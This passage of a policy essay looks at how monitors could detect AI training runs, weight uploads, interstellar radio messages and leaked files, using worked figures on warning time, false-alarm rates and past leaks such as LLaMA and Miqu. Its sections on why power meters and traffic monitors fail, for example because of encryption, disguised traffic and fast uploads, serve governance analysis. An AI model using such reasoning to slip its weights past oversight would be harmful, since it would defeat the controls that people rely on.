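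Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether a meter on a whole facility could do the same. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, and the site's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Serving customers produces no such rhythm, because requests arrive at random. The training rhythm drifts as parts overheat or slow down, so the researchers used a method from sonar for tracking a tone that changes pitch. In their simulations, with a meter that takes two samples a second, it detected at least 96% of training runs that nobody was trying to hide, at a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute reading. They have not tested it on a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm also triggers it.

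A different approach compares what the chips are doing with what the operator says they are doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the supply of one chip, recorded the current during permitted work, and flagged anything that looked different. The median delay between the start of undeclared training and the alarm was three seconds.

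These are good results for a field that had almost none a year earlier, but they all concern production rather than release. A computer can send a file of weights without using the AI chips, so a meter that detects training within seconds would show nothing unusual while someone copied the finished model.

### Warning time for four kinds of act

The inequality for nuclear material carries over to other acts if the response is divided into a decision and an intervention:

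*W* > *n* + *d* + *i*.

Here *W* is the warning time, *n* is the time a monitor needs to notice the first sign, *d* is the time somebody needs to decide what to do, and *i* is the time needed to carry out that decision. The response times below and the three years for the enrichment plant are assumptions.

| Act | Warning time | Notice | Decide | Intervene | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building an enrichment plant and making material for one bomb | 3 years | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 18 months to spare |
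| Training run at a site with a power meter | 51 days | 1 day | 14 days | 1 day | 35 days to spare |
| Uploading one terabyte, with the owner's staff watching | 2.2 hours | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 58 minutes to spare |
| The same upload, with a foreign inspectorate watching | 2.2 hours | 10 minutes | 1 day | 1 day | 46 hours late |
| Posting a paper | 0.02 seconds | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 75 minutes late |

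For the training run, the slow part is the governments' decision. If they took two months to agree, they would miss a run at an existing site. They would have more time if the developer first had to build the site, but less than with most heavy industry. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days, and Epoch AI (2025) found that even gigawatt sites can take two years or less.

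The upload row is surprising because two hours is long enough for an alert security team inside the company to cut the connection. Stopping the upload halfway helps, since part of a weights file is not a working model. But on a line ten times as fast, the transfer takes 13 minutes and the same team would be an hour late. An outside body that has to consult anyone would be too late on either line. With a paper, nobody has time to react, and half of it may be enough to give away the idea, so only a check before posting can help.

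Deliberate releases often come with much longer notice, but from a different source, the developer's own announcement. Willison's note on Kimi K3, dated 27 July 2026, mentions that Moonshot had promised the weights earlier that month. That gave anyone who objected days or weeks to say so, whereas an employee planning to leak the file would not have announced it.

A monitor also has to watch for an upload for longer than for a training run. A forbidden training run ends after some weeks, but someone can upload the weights at any time from the end of training for as long as a copy exists. There are usually many copies. Barnett points out that developers use many instances of the weights at once during training, on different hardware, and save many intermediate versions.

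### A million false alarms for ten real ones

Even two hours are enough only if somebody believes the alarm. Suppose that a billion large transfers cross the world's networks in a year and that ten of them are illicit. A detector catches 99% of the illicit ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, which would be excellent performance. It raises 9.9 true alarms on average and about a million false ones. In general, if a fraction *π* of transfers is illicit, the detector's sensitivity is *s* and its false-alarm rate is *f*, the chance that a given alarm is real is

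*πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

With these figures, about one alarm in 101,000 would be real. If each alarm took an hour to check, checking them all would take about 550 people working full time. Each would find a real case about once in 56 years, and would stop taking alarms seriously long before then.

Nobody has counted the transfers, so the figures of a billion transfers and ten illicit ones are round guesses. The conclusion holds even if both are far off. With a thousand illicit transfers a year instead of ten, 999 alarms in a thousand would still be false. Better sensitivity would hardly help, since at ten illicit transfers a year, a detector that missed nothing would catch only one more every ten years. The false-alarm rate matters much more, and at the same ten a year, it would have to fall to about one in 100 million for half the alarms to be real.

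Practical experience also supports this, though the evidence is anecdotal. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that have escaped human control, quotes a security engineer on years of attempts to flag odd server or browser behaviour automatically: "we never really succeeded at that".

The most effective remedy is to watch fewer places. Suppose that twenty companies hold the models that matter, that each makes a thousand large outgoing transfers a year, and that five of the ten illicit transfers start at those companies. The same detector then raises 20 false alarms and about five true ones. One alarm in five is real, an improvement by a factor of about 20,000, and a handful of people could investigate them all. But the monitor misses the five transfers that start elsewhere, such as with a contractor or a thief who already has a copy. The method works best while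 few parties hold the information and stops working once many do.

A second test also helps. If it too had a 0.1% false-alarm rate, and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, it would reduce the million false alarms to a thousand. In practice, an innocent transfer that triggers one test often triggers the other for the same reason, so the gain would be smaller.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes about the most complete monitoring of known holders possible, using a gateway device that captures all traffic entering and leaving an AI cluster in a form that rival states could both trust. The device is so far a schematic design. It would store the traffic for later verification, so it would help to prove a leak and perhaps deter one, but it would not stop one unless someone examined the record during the hours the transfer took.

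The same calculation applies to power meters, which would raise far fewer false alarms if they measured whole facilities instead of single chips. Kimpson's probe raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. One event is too few to establish a rate, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts. At a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute reading, these would produce about 1,400 false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues also combine a day's readings into one verdict with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which for 500 sites means one false alarm every two days, a number inspectors could handle. A daily verdict is soon enough to detect training, which lasts for weeks, but too late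 for an upload.

### When the physical traces are identical

Better sensors would not solve the problem for transfers. A terabyte of model weights takes the same time and electricity to send over a given line as a terabyte of film or random numbers. The files differ only in the order of their ones and zeros. An instrument can measure the physical property that makes enriched uranium forbidden, but a file is forbidden because of what its content enables someone to do, which no measurement of power, heat or volume can reveal.

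To tell such transfers apart, a monitor has to read their content. Nearly all commercial traffic uses encryption, which hides the content in transit, so in practice the monitor has to read it at one end, with the holder's cooperation or by intrusion. Senders can also disguise traffic, which further lowers the detector's sensitivity.

Sometimes a monitor cannot classify a release even from its content. Moonshot's upload of Kimi K3 was a product launch, but it would have been a theft if an employee had sent the same file to the same site a week earlier without permission. A company that copies weights to its own second data centre, or to a partner under contract, also sends the same bytes as a thief would. These cases differ in who agreed to the transfer, which a monitor can learn only from people and their records. Papers are even harder to classify, because two papers of equal length may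 report a harmless result and a dangerous one, and telling them apart can take an expert, who then also knows the dangerous result.

Compute monitoring has a mild form of the same problem, because the power draw can fit a false account of what the computing was for. A monitor can partly address this by checking whether the account is plausible. Baker and colleagues remark that a large AI company would arouse suspicion if it claimed to have spent a billion dollars of computing on weather simulations. This check works for acts that cost a billion dollars, because few parties can afford them and all of them have to explain themselves, but it does not work for an act that takes a few cents of electricity.

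### How long production will stay visible

Someone who knows which sites can train a leading model also knows where its weights will first exist and roughly when. They can use this to make a short list of who holds the weights.

Size also still offers some protection. If a holder limited all outgoing traffic from the machines that store the weights to one megabit per second, a terabyte would take 93 days to leave, which would give even a slow inspectorate time to respond. A three-megabyte paper would take 24 seconds. Large models are therefore much easier to guard than short findings, if the holder accepts the inconvenience and nobody physically removes a drive. This advantage is slightly weaker if files grow more slowly than models do, as they did from Kimi K2 to K3, when the number of parameters rose 2.8-fold but the file grew only 1.6-fold.

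Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argues that governments that may one day want to restrain dangerous models should be ready to act at the training stage, because controlling everyone who could run a finished model is far harder. The arithmetic supports this. But Barnett concedes that nobody knows what a model will be able to do before someone has trained it. A rule that stops training early enough will therefore stop many harmless models too, and people who think dangerous models are rare will consider the rule too restrictive.

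The plan also depends on training runs staying large. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Grok 4 needed 200,000 chips for 51 days. To match it in the same time with 10,000 chips, close to the fewest that satellites reliably find, developers would need methods 20 times as efficient. That would take 2.7 years from the original run at a factor of 3 a year, or about nine months at a factor of 60. At the same rates, 1,000 chips, well below the satellite limit, would be enough after 4.8 years or 1.3 years. This range is too wide to be much use in designing a treaty, but even at the slower rate, training to a fixed level of capability would stay visible to satellites for only a few years.

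Ostrovsky reports that the power needed to train a frontier model has instead roughly doubled each year, because developers put the savings into larger models. Epoch AI estimates that training drew about 5 megawatts for GPT-3 in 2020, 19 for GPT-4 in 2023 and 110 for Grok 3 in 2025. So outsiders can detect frontier training fairly easily, but they gradually lose the ability to detect the training of models that only match last year's frontier. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else or from reaching a fixed level of ability, which is the more likely danger for weapons knowledge.

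Producing a finding may become hard to observe sooner than producing a model does. A result that once took a laboratory and a team of specialists left traces in purchases, hiring and conference talks. If an AI system produces it by running an existing model, the work looks from outside like a data centre serving customers. Barnett raises this for AI research, where models able to do the work could make rapid progress without a new large training run. Experiments on physical materials will still need a laboratory, but mathematics and the search for software flaws never did, and in those fields producing a finding can now be almost as hard to see as releasing it.

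## Messages into space: signal calculations and the record of transmissions

A message to another star seems easier to monitor than an upload or a paper, because the sender needs a large dish and a powerful transmitter. Whether that equipment warns anyone of a message depends on what else its operators use it for. The message's importance depends partly on how far away somebody could detect it, which is fairly easy to calculate from physics.

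### How far a signal can be detected

Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025), in *Earth Detecting Earth*, asked how far away a copy of Earth could detect the real one, with today's technology at both ends. A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance as it spreads. The receiver adds noise of its own, which averages out slowly as the observer listens for longer. The greatest distance at which the signal still stands out from the noise is

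*d* = √(EIRP / (4π × SNR × SEFD)) × (*τ*/Δ*ν*)^(1/4).

- *d* is the distance in metres, and EIRP is the effective power of the beam in watts.
- SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is how far the signal must exceed the random variation of the noise before the observer counts it as a detection.
- SEFD, the system equivalent flux density, describes the receiver's noise as the strength of a radio source that would deliver the same power. A sensitive telescope has a low value. Astronomers measure it in janskys, and one jansky is 10^−26 watts per square metre per hertz.
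- *τ* is the listening time in seconds.
- Δ*ν* is the bandwidth in hertz, the range of frequencies that the signal occupies.

Planetary radar, which astronomers use to bounce radio waves off planets and asteroids, has the longest range. The radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico had an EIRP of 20 terawatts (2 × 10^13 watts). Sheikh and colleagues use the Square Kilometre Array (SKA), a radio telescope under construction, as the receiver, with an SEFD of 1.5 janskys, and they require an SNR of 5. The square root is then 4.6 × 10^18 metres, or about 487 light years. A radar tone can be as narrow as 0.01 hertz, so the last factor is (3,600/0.01)^(1/4), or 24.5, for an hour of listening. Multiplying the two gives a range of about 12,000 light years.

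| Transmitter | EIRP | Range in light years |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary radar | 20 terawatts | 12,000 |
| Deep Space Network, NASA's dishes for distant spacecraft | 965 megawatts | 65 |
| The world's mobile phone networks | 4 gigawatts | 4.0 |
| A Voyager spacecraft | 1.32 megawatts | 0.97 |

The first and last ranges follow from the published inputs, but the middle two are rougher. The same inputs give 83 light years for the Deep Space Network and, if the phone signal fills its full 20-megahertz band, only 0.8 for mobile networks. The table's EIRP for the Deep Space Network also looks too low. *Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations That Employ an Earth-level Deep Space Network* (Fan, Wright and Lazio, 2025) describes a typical transmission as 20 kilowatts from a 70-metre dish that concentrates the power about 21 million times. The resulting EIRP is 420 gigawatts, over 400 times the table's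 figure. But the paper also assumes a bandwidth of 1,000 hertz instead of 0.01, and the two differences nearly cancel when calculating the range. With the paper's values and the SKA as receiver, the formula gives 97 light years.

The 12,000 light years apply to a steady tone, which carries no information. A message has to vary, and the variation spreads its power over a wider band. Sheikh and colleagues do not calculate the range of the message that Arecibo sent in 1974, but their formula gives an estimate. The message was about 10 hertz wide and lasted just under three minutes, so the last factor in the formula falls from 24.5 to (180/10)^(1/4), or about 2.1, and the range falls to roughly 1,000 light years. The message was aimed at M13, a star cluster about 24,000 light years away.

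Even 1,000 light years is probably too high, because it assumes the radar's full power. Zaitsev's table of past transmissions in *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* lists the message's energy as 83 megajoules over three minutes, or about 460 kilowatts. This is less than half of the megawatt that the radar could later produce. Reducing the EIRP in proportion lowers the range to about 680 light years. A receiver in M13 would have to be more than a thousand times as sensitive as the SKA to detect the signal at all. To read the picture in the message, it would also have to detect each of the 1,679 bits separately. Each bit lasted about a tenth of a second, so the SKA could have read them only out to about 100 light years.

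### The messages sent so far

The first radio message from the Evpatoria station in Crimea was a radar test. In November 1962, Soviet scientists sent the Russian word for peace towards Venus in Morse code, followed by "Lenin" and "USSR". Williams (2026) explains in *A Brief-ish History of METI. Part II* that they mainly wanted to try out the station, and that the echo came back about four and a half minutes later. Later senders aimed at the stars. Cortellesi (2020) counts 16 messages to 26 targets in *Reworking the SETI Paradox*, including the following.

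| Message | Sent | Sender and transmitter | Target and distance in light years | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arecibo message | 16 November 1974 | Frank Drake, Carl Sagan and colleagues, from Arecibo | M13, about 24,000 | Around the year 26,000 |
| Cosmic Call 1 | 24 May to 1 July 1999 | Team Encounter, a Texas company, with Zaitsev, from Evpatoria | Four stars, 52 to 71 | 2051 to 2069 |
| Teen Age Message | 29 August to 4 September 2001 | Zaitsev and colleagues, from Evpatoria | Six stars, 46 to 69 | 2047 to 2070 |
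| Cosmic Call 2 | 6 July 2003 | Team Encounter with Zaitsev, from Evpatoria | Five stars, 33 to 46 | 2036 to 2049 |
| Sónar Calling GJ273b | October 2017, repeated in May 2018 | The Sónar music festival with METI International, from a radar near Tromsø, Norway | Luyten's Star, 12.4 | From 2030 |

Arecibo sent its message during a ceremony for its upgraded equipment. Cornell University, which ran the observatory, calls the occasion symbolic, according to EconoTimes' *Arecibo's 1974 Message Demonstrated Its Upgraded Radio Telescope*. The choice of target is consistent with that, since no reply could arrive before about the year 50,000.

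Cosmic Call 1 was a weaker signal, with an EIRP of about one terawatt, but it had a much better chance of being noticed because its targets were hundreds of times closer and each received about four hours of transmission. *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate* (Billingham and Benford, 2011) calculates the signal's range in two ways. A telescope on the scale of the SKA could read the text out to 19 light years, well short of the nearest of the four target stars. If its operators instead added up the energy of the whole four hours, they could detect the signal out to 648 light years but could not read the text. A dish like Evpatoria's could do the same out to 108 light years. Astronomers at the target stars with equipment like ours could therefore detect a possibly artificial pulse of energy but learn nothing else from it.

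Zaitsev is more optimistic, and calculates that Evpatoria can send 60 readable bits per second over 70 light years. He assumes a receiving antenna of a million square metres, about nine times as sensitive as the one Billingham and Benford assume. With that antenna, their formula gives about 75 light years at the same data rate, which is close to his result.

The message to Luyten's Star could bring the earliest answer of the five. It should arrive in 2030, and an immediate reply could reach Earth in 2042.

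### Who could notice a transmission, and when

A 70-metre dish is too large to hide, so outsiders can easily list the sites capable of sending a strong signal. Zaitsev named three: Arecibo, Evpatoria and Goldstone in California. Arecibo collapsed in 2020, but Goldstone can still send a signal about as strong as the 1974 Arecibo message. Its radar transmits 480 kilowatts from a 70-metre dish at a shorter wavelength than Arecibo's, and the antenna formula that Billingham and Benford use gives it an EIRP of about 10 terawatts.

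The list can't be used to detect a message, because such sites routinely transmit for other reasons. Goldstone tracks asteroids and commands spacecraft, and the Tromsø radar studies the upper atmosphere. Electricity use would not reveal a message either. The Arecibo message radiated 23 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an American household uses in a day, and Cosmic Call 1 radiated 2,400 in total. A message differs from ordinary work only in where the antenna points, when it transmits and what it sends.

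Outsiders can sometimes learn where a dish is pointing and when it transmits. NASA publishes the schedules of its Deep Space Network, and Fan and colleagues used twenty years of them to map the directions of its transmissions. Most beams lay close to the plane of the planets' orbits. A strong beam in another direction, with no spacecraft or asteroid in its path, would puzzle anyone who knew about it. But the schedules list only targets and planned times, not power or content, and most people who consult them do so after the transmission. Detecting the beam directly takes luck. At its narrowest, the beam of a 70-metre dish is 0.038 degrees wide, less than a tenth of the Moon's apparent width, and a monitor outside it would pick up faint stray radiation at best.

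The observatory's staff, who approve the schedule and set up the transmitter, are the most likely to notice in time, along with anyone the senders have told. Senders usually tell many people because they need money and want attention. Cosmic Call cost around $100,000, much of it from small donations, according to Centauri Dreams' *Freelancing an Interstellar Message* (2016), which draws on an essay by the science writer Michael Chorost. About 20 people helped to send it.

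According to Chorost, that publicity led Ukraine's space agency to halt Cosmic Call 1 after Evpatoria had sent the message to the first star. Zaitsev recalled that the Western press coverage had alarmed officials in Kyiv, who had also heard that the transmissions were dangerous and that American stations had refused to make them. He went to Kyiv to reassure them, and the transmissions resumed on 30 June. The details rest largely on Zaitsev's memory, but his table of sessions shows a gap between 24 May and 30 June. The agency had acted on press coverage and rumours, without any measurements, and by the time it let the work continue, the first message had been travelling for five weeks.

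The warning-time condition for uploads and training runs can also be applied to messages into space. Objectors get weeks of warning if a message is publicised, but outsiders get none if it is unannounced. Stopping a message halfway also achieves less than cutting off an upload, since half a radio message can still attract attention. The range at which a signal's energy can be detected is proportional to the fourth root of its duration. Cutting one of Cosmic Call's four-hour sessions to 15 minutes would have halved the range from 648 light years to 324, which is still several times the distance to the target.

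Repeated messages give objectors more time to act. An organiser of one project told Nautilus that it would repeat its signal from the Jamesburg dish in California for up to a month every year. Anyone who noticed the first burst could try to prevent the rest but could not recall the first.

### Whether Earth has already revealed itself

Many supporters of METI think it is too late to hide. Zaitsev points to the military warning radars that the United States and Russia have run day and night since the 1960s. According to Cortellesi, the astronomer Seth Shostak and Douglas Vakoch, who heads METI International, argue more broadly that any civilisation with somewhat better equipment than ours could pick up the ordinary radio traffic that leaks into space.

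Billingham and Benford reply that television stations aim most of their power at the ground, and that a large dish such as Parkes in Australia could not detect what escapes even if it were at the nearest star, 4.25 light years away. At 50 light years, a listener would need an antenna of about a square kilometre. Shostak once suggested that an antenna the size of Chicago could find us from a few hundred light years. Billingham and Benford estimate that it would cost $60 trillion, close to the world's annual output at the time. Signals from the mobile networks in Sheikh and colleagues' table could not be detected at the nearest star either. Cold War radars were easier to detect, but their successors spread each signal over many frequencies.

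Asteroid radars are far stronger, but they seldom point at a star. Billingham and Benford estimate a chance of about 2% that the Arecibo radar's beam crosses one of the 2,000 Sun-like stars within 100 light years. The radar sends its most detectable signal for only about an hour a year, or a ten-thousandth of the time. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about two in a million that someone there looks at the right moment. Their estimate is too high, because the beam width they state covers about a fortieth of the sky area they assume.

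Signals to spacecraft are a better example for Zaitsev's side, because they follow a pattern that an observer could use. Space agencies often transmit towards Mars, and the beam continues past the planet. Fan and colleagues find that an observer who watched when Earth and Mars were lined up from their point of view would have had a 77% chance of catching a transmission. This applies only to observers near the plane of the planets' orbits and within range. A telescope like the 100-metre dish at Green Bank in West Virginia could detect a typical transmission from about 23 light years away.

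Cortellesi objects that this exchange is too narrow, since Earth's air has shown signs of life for billions of years and now also contains industrial pollutants. City lights are another sign. For astronomers with our equipment, these signs are much weaker evidence than radio. Sheikh and colleagues find that planetary radar is detectable about a thousand times farther away than any non-radio sign. But a civilisation millions of years older than ours could have far better telescopes, and the case for hiding from it is weak.

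The argument from leakage also undermines the case for sending messages. If everyone in range already knows we are here, they cannot learn it from a message, and Zaitsev's stated aim of letting others know they are not alone has already been achieved. A message makes a difference to receivers who had not noticed Earth, or who had noticed it and were waiting for a sign of interest. In both cases it changes what the receivers do, and the dispute is about whether that would be good or bad for us.

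### The case for a moratorium and the case against

Billingham and Benford ask for a halt to all transmissions until international consultations reach a consensus. They cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who compared contact with a more advanced species to Columbus's arrival in the Caribbean. They argue that nobody can show the risk is zero, and that NASA already takes precautions against a similar uncertainty. For example, it quarantined the Apollo 11 crew in case they had brought back something infectious.

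They also think sending is poor value. A beacon that could reach 1,000 light years would cost $1.2 billion if it sent short pulses and $6.8 billion if it ran continuously. For about $2 billion, the SKA could search the whole galaxy for such beacons. Listening doesn't require waiting for an answer, and it produces useful astronomy even if nobody is there.

According to their own calculations, though, past messages were faint and unlikely to be noticed even at nearby stars, which makes the moratorium less urgent. Their case is stronger for future transmissions, because they expect engineers to one day use microwave beams to push spacecraft or carry power, with an EIRP of about 10^17 watts, 5,000 times that of the Arecibo radar. But a moratorium on messages would not cover those beams, because nobody would be sending them as messages.

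Zaitsev mainly argues that if every civilisation only listens, nobody will ever hear anything. Vakoch presents METI as an experiment to test whether a deliberate signal brings a reply, and suggests that observatories judge proposals by peer review, as they do other uses of a telescope. Peer review can assess whether an experiment is well designed, but a panel of astronomers has no special competence to accept a risk on everyone's behalf. A rejected team could also apply to another observatory, so the unilateralist's curse would still apply.

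Cortellesi doubts that attacking Earth would make sense for any civilisation. One 1,000 light years away would be acting on information 1,000 years old. By the time it responded, humanity might have died out or become too strong to attack. A civilisation able to cross such distances for resources could presumably find them closer to home. These arguments make some scenarios less likely, but they assume that extraterrestrials would weigh risks and benefits as we do, which Cortellesi elsewhere says nobody can know.

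Cortellesi also objects to Hawking's view that humanity should wait until it is more mature, arguing that if we are not ready for contact, we should stop listening too, which would be absurd. But listening keeps the choice open, because people who detect a signal can still decide not to answer.

### Whether the risk question is undecidable

A moratorium makes most sense if people can use the time to learn something. In *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, Haqq-Misra (2018) claims to prove that they cannot, short of actually discovering another civilisation. The value of sending is

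*U* = *p*⟨*M*⟩ − *C*,

where *p* is the probability that someone detects the message, ⟨*M*⟩ is the expected value to humanity of their response, and *C* is the cost. Supporters and opponents disagree about whether ⟨*M*⟩ is positive or negative. Haqq-Misra calls this question *undecidable*, a term from computer science for a problem that no program can solve in every case. The proof has four steps.

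1. Suppose that a program takes in all our observations and tells us whether contact would be good or bad, or else remains undecided.
2. Write a second program that stops if the first one reaches an answer, and otherwise never stops.
3. Asking whether our observations settle the matter is now the same as asking whether the second program stops.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will stop. The question about contact must therefore be undecidable too.

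The first three steps are fine, but the fourth does not follow from them. Turing's result applies to all programs taken together, and it is often obvious whether a particular program will stop, as with one that prints a word and ends. Almost any question can be rephrased as a question about whether some program stops, including easy ones such as whether 91 is a prime number. To prove undecidability, Haqq-Misra would need to show the reverse, that anyone who could solve the contact problem could use the solution to solve Turing's problem for every program, but does not attempt this. The first program in the paper also has only three possible states, and computer scientists can always work out whether a machine that simple will stop on a given input.

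Undecidability is the wrong term in any case, because it applies to infinite collections of questions, and whether contact would harm humanity is a single question. Either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" answers it correctly. We do not know which, but evidence can reduce that ignorance.

The informal claim behind the proof, that nobody can tell good outcomes from bad ones before detecting a civilisation, is more plausible. Haqq-Misra takes it from an earlier paper by Alan Penny. Better telescopes may show how many nearby planets could support life, which would improve estimates of *p*, but they would reveal little about how the inhabitants might treat us. Haqq-Misra is therefore probably right that a moratorium "until we know more" would in practice ban sending until a search succeeds. Its supporters could openly accept this, but they would then have to defend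 a ban that may last for centuries and has no set review date.

Haqq-Misra describes three policies. One forbids sending messages on the assumption that contact would be harmful, and another encourages it on the assumption that contact would be beneficial. The third, *preliminary neutrality*, sets ⟨*M*⟩ at zero, so that only the cost counts and anyone willing to pay may transmit until a civilisation is found. But not knowing whether ⟨*M*⟩ is positive or negative is no reason to set it at zero. Someone who thinks extinction slightly more likely than an equally large benefit should give it a negative value. Haqq-Misra also cites the lack of replies so far as evidence for neutrality. This is very weak evidence, because only one of the better-known messages, sent to the star Altair in 1983, has had time to bring a reply, which was due in 2017 at the earliest.

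### Rules for replies but not for first messages

The rules scientists have agreed on apply only after somebody finds a signal. The International Academy of Astronautics, a non-governmental organisation, adopted its first declaration of these rules in 1989, drafted a supplement on replies in 1995 and shortened the declaration in 2010. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) describes a revision that began in 2022. The clause on replies caused the most difficulty. A 2024 draft was stricter than the 2010 text, an August 2025 draft offered a milder alternative, and the next version a month later again ruled out any reply before consultations.

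The final text, the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), took effect on 1 June. Under the declaration, researchers should cooperate with consultations through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies after a confirmed detection. Until the outcome of those consultations is known, "no reply should be sent." The declaration leaves the consultation procedure to a separate agreement, which has not yet been concluded. According to a footnote, the declaration does not address messages sent before any confirmed detection.

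This has the odd result that an astronomer who has found another civilisation should wait for the United Nations before transmitting, but one who has found nothing may transmit to any star without asking. Billingham and Benford criticised these priorities in 2011, arguing that consultation matters even more when the senders know nothing about who might receive the message. The committee's remit may partly explain the difference. Garrett and colleagues say some suggestions fell outside it, and Zaitsev, from the opposite side of the dispute, had long argued that a committee on searching was the wrong body to rule on sending.

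The rule on replies also has limited force. The declaration is non-binding guidance, as Scientific American points out. It addresses people who search for signals, so it does not cover a music festival or a company that rents a transmitter. It is also unclear how many people support it. According to the academy's announcement, *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Astronomy-based Search* (2026), more than 350 researchers and practitioners took part in the revision. Garrett and colleagues report that they invited over 350 people to comment on the August 2025 draft and received 30 responses.

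Billingham and Benford also made a more modest proposal that both sides could accept without agreeing about the risk. They want senders to publish the power, frequency, bandwidth and content format of every transmission in a public database, so that others can calculate how far away it is detectable. The database would not stop anyone from transmitting, but it would show which stars might answer and in which year to start listening.

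## Attempts to take back leaked files: case histories

No one can take back a radio signal, but people do try to retract leaked files. Their success depends less on how quickly the owner reacts than one might expect.

| What got out | Public from | First documented demand for removal | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A key for decrypting film discs | 11 February 2007 | 17 April 2007 | 65 days |
| Design files for a plastic pistol | 6 May 2013 | 8 May 2013 | 2 days |
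| Weights of Meta's LLaMA | 3 March 2023 | 20 March 2023 | 17 days |
| Weights of Mistral's Miqu | Late January 2024 | None known | – |
| Source code of Anthropic's Claude Code | 31 March 2026 | 31 March 2026 | Under a day |

### A disc key and a pistol

Film studios encrypted HD DVD and Blu-ray discs with a system called AACS. In February 2007 a member of an internet forum worked out a key, a 16-byte number, that could decrypt every such disc then on sale. Two months later, lawyers for the body that licensed AACS told websites to remove the number. Digg, a news site where readers voted on stories, complied on 1 May by deleting posts that contained it. Users reposted the number faster than the staff could delete it, and Digg's founder gave up that evening. People also printed the number on T-shirts and sang it. A Google search found about 9,400 pages with the number on 1 May and nearly 300,000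 the next day. Such counts are rough, but it is hard to explain so large a rise except by the attempt to remove the number.

The licensing body also changed the key on new discs so that the leaked one could not open them. Someone published the new key about a week before those discs reached the shops, and the old key still opened the old discs. Even so, making a leaked secret useless is often the best response, and it does not depend on deleting copies. People do this when they change a stolen password or patch a flaw in their software. It does not work for model weights, because they are useful in themselves and do not give access to anything the developer still controls.

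Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by the law student Cody Wilson, gave far more notice of its pistol, announcing in the summer of 2012 that it would design a gun for anyone with a 3D printer. The company that had leased it a printer took the machine back that autumn. But the US State Department wrote to the group only after the files were online, telling it to take them down while officials considered whether posting them amounted to exporting arms without a licence. The group complied, but by its own count people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days, and copies stayed up on file-sharing sites.

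The order did restrain the group, which in 2018 was still fighting in court for the right to publish. A government can enforce an order like this against a known publisher, but it can do little about 100,000 people who have already downloaded the files. Nobody knows how many of them owned a printer or ever tried to print a gun.

### LLaMA and Miqu

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers, whom it approved case by case. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and CyberScoop reported that the model was soon easy to get by torrent. In a torrent, everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it on to others, so there is no central server to switch off.

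Meta could have foreseen the leak, because every researcher it approved received a complete copy. If Meta had approved 1,000 people and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the file on, the chance of at least one leak would have been 63%. US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal later complained in a letter that Meta's vetting seemed minimal (*Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, Hawley's office, 2023).

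*Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) covered the leak in Fortune the following Wednesday. Meta's notice to GitHub, the largest site for sharing program code, is dated 20 March, 17 days after the link appeared. At two bytes per parameter, the biggest LLaMA model takes up 130 gigabytes and can be sent over a gigabit line in about 17 minutes. At that rate, one person with a copy could have sent about 1,400 more in those 17 days.

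In the notice, Meta (2023) asserted copyright and asked GitHub to disable the repository (project folder) for llama-dl. GitHub disabled it along with its *forks*, the linked copies that other users had made, 403 repositories in total. But llama-dl was a script that downloaded the weights from elsewhere, so disabling it removed a convenient way to get LLaMA but not the weights themselves. It was also unclear whether copyright protects weights, since a program calculates them and no author writes them.

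The question soon mattered less, because in July 2023 Meta released the weights of a better model, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use. The LLaMA leak therefore can't show how a determined recall over several years would have gone.

Mistral, a French AI company, did not try to recall its leaked model. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model named Miqu, and people began to guess where it came from. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it, VentureBeat reported. The file was a compressed copy of an old model that Mistral had built on Llama 2. According to The Decoder, it matched or beat Mistral's strongest open model in most early tests, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. On the page where the file was posted, Mensch suggested that the user consider crediting Mistral.

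Mistral had little reason to worry about the leak of an old model, and it had already published other weights by torrent itself. It had also watermarked the customer's copy, hiding a mark in the file that could identify it later. A watermark can help to establish whose copy leaked, and may make people who know about it more careful, but it cannot bring the file back.

Both files escaped from people who had them with permission, so a monitor watching Meta's or Mistral's data centres would have missed both leaks.

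### Claude Code, leaked twice

The best documented leak from an AI company since then involved source code. Claude Code is a program by Anthropic that lets its Claude models write and run software on a customer's computer. Anthropic normally sends customers the program in a compressed form that people can barely read. On 30 or 31 March 2026, it mistakenly included a file that translates the compressed form back into the original. *Inside Claude Code* reports that an intern at a blockchain company noticed the file and published more than 512,000 lines of code. The leak did not expose any model weights, and Anthropic attributed it to human error in packaging (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*).

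Nolan reports that an early version of the same program had exposed its code in February 2025, so Anthropic had a warning of sorts, though nobody outside the company did.

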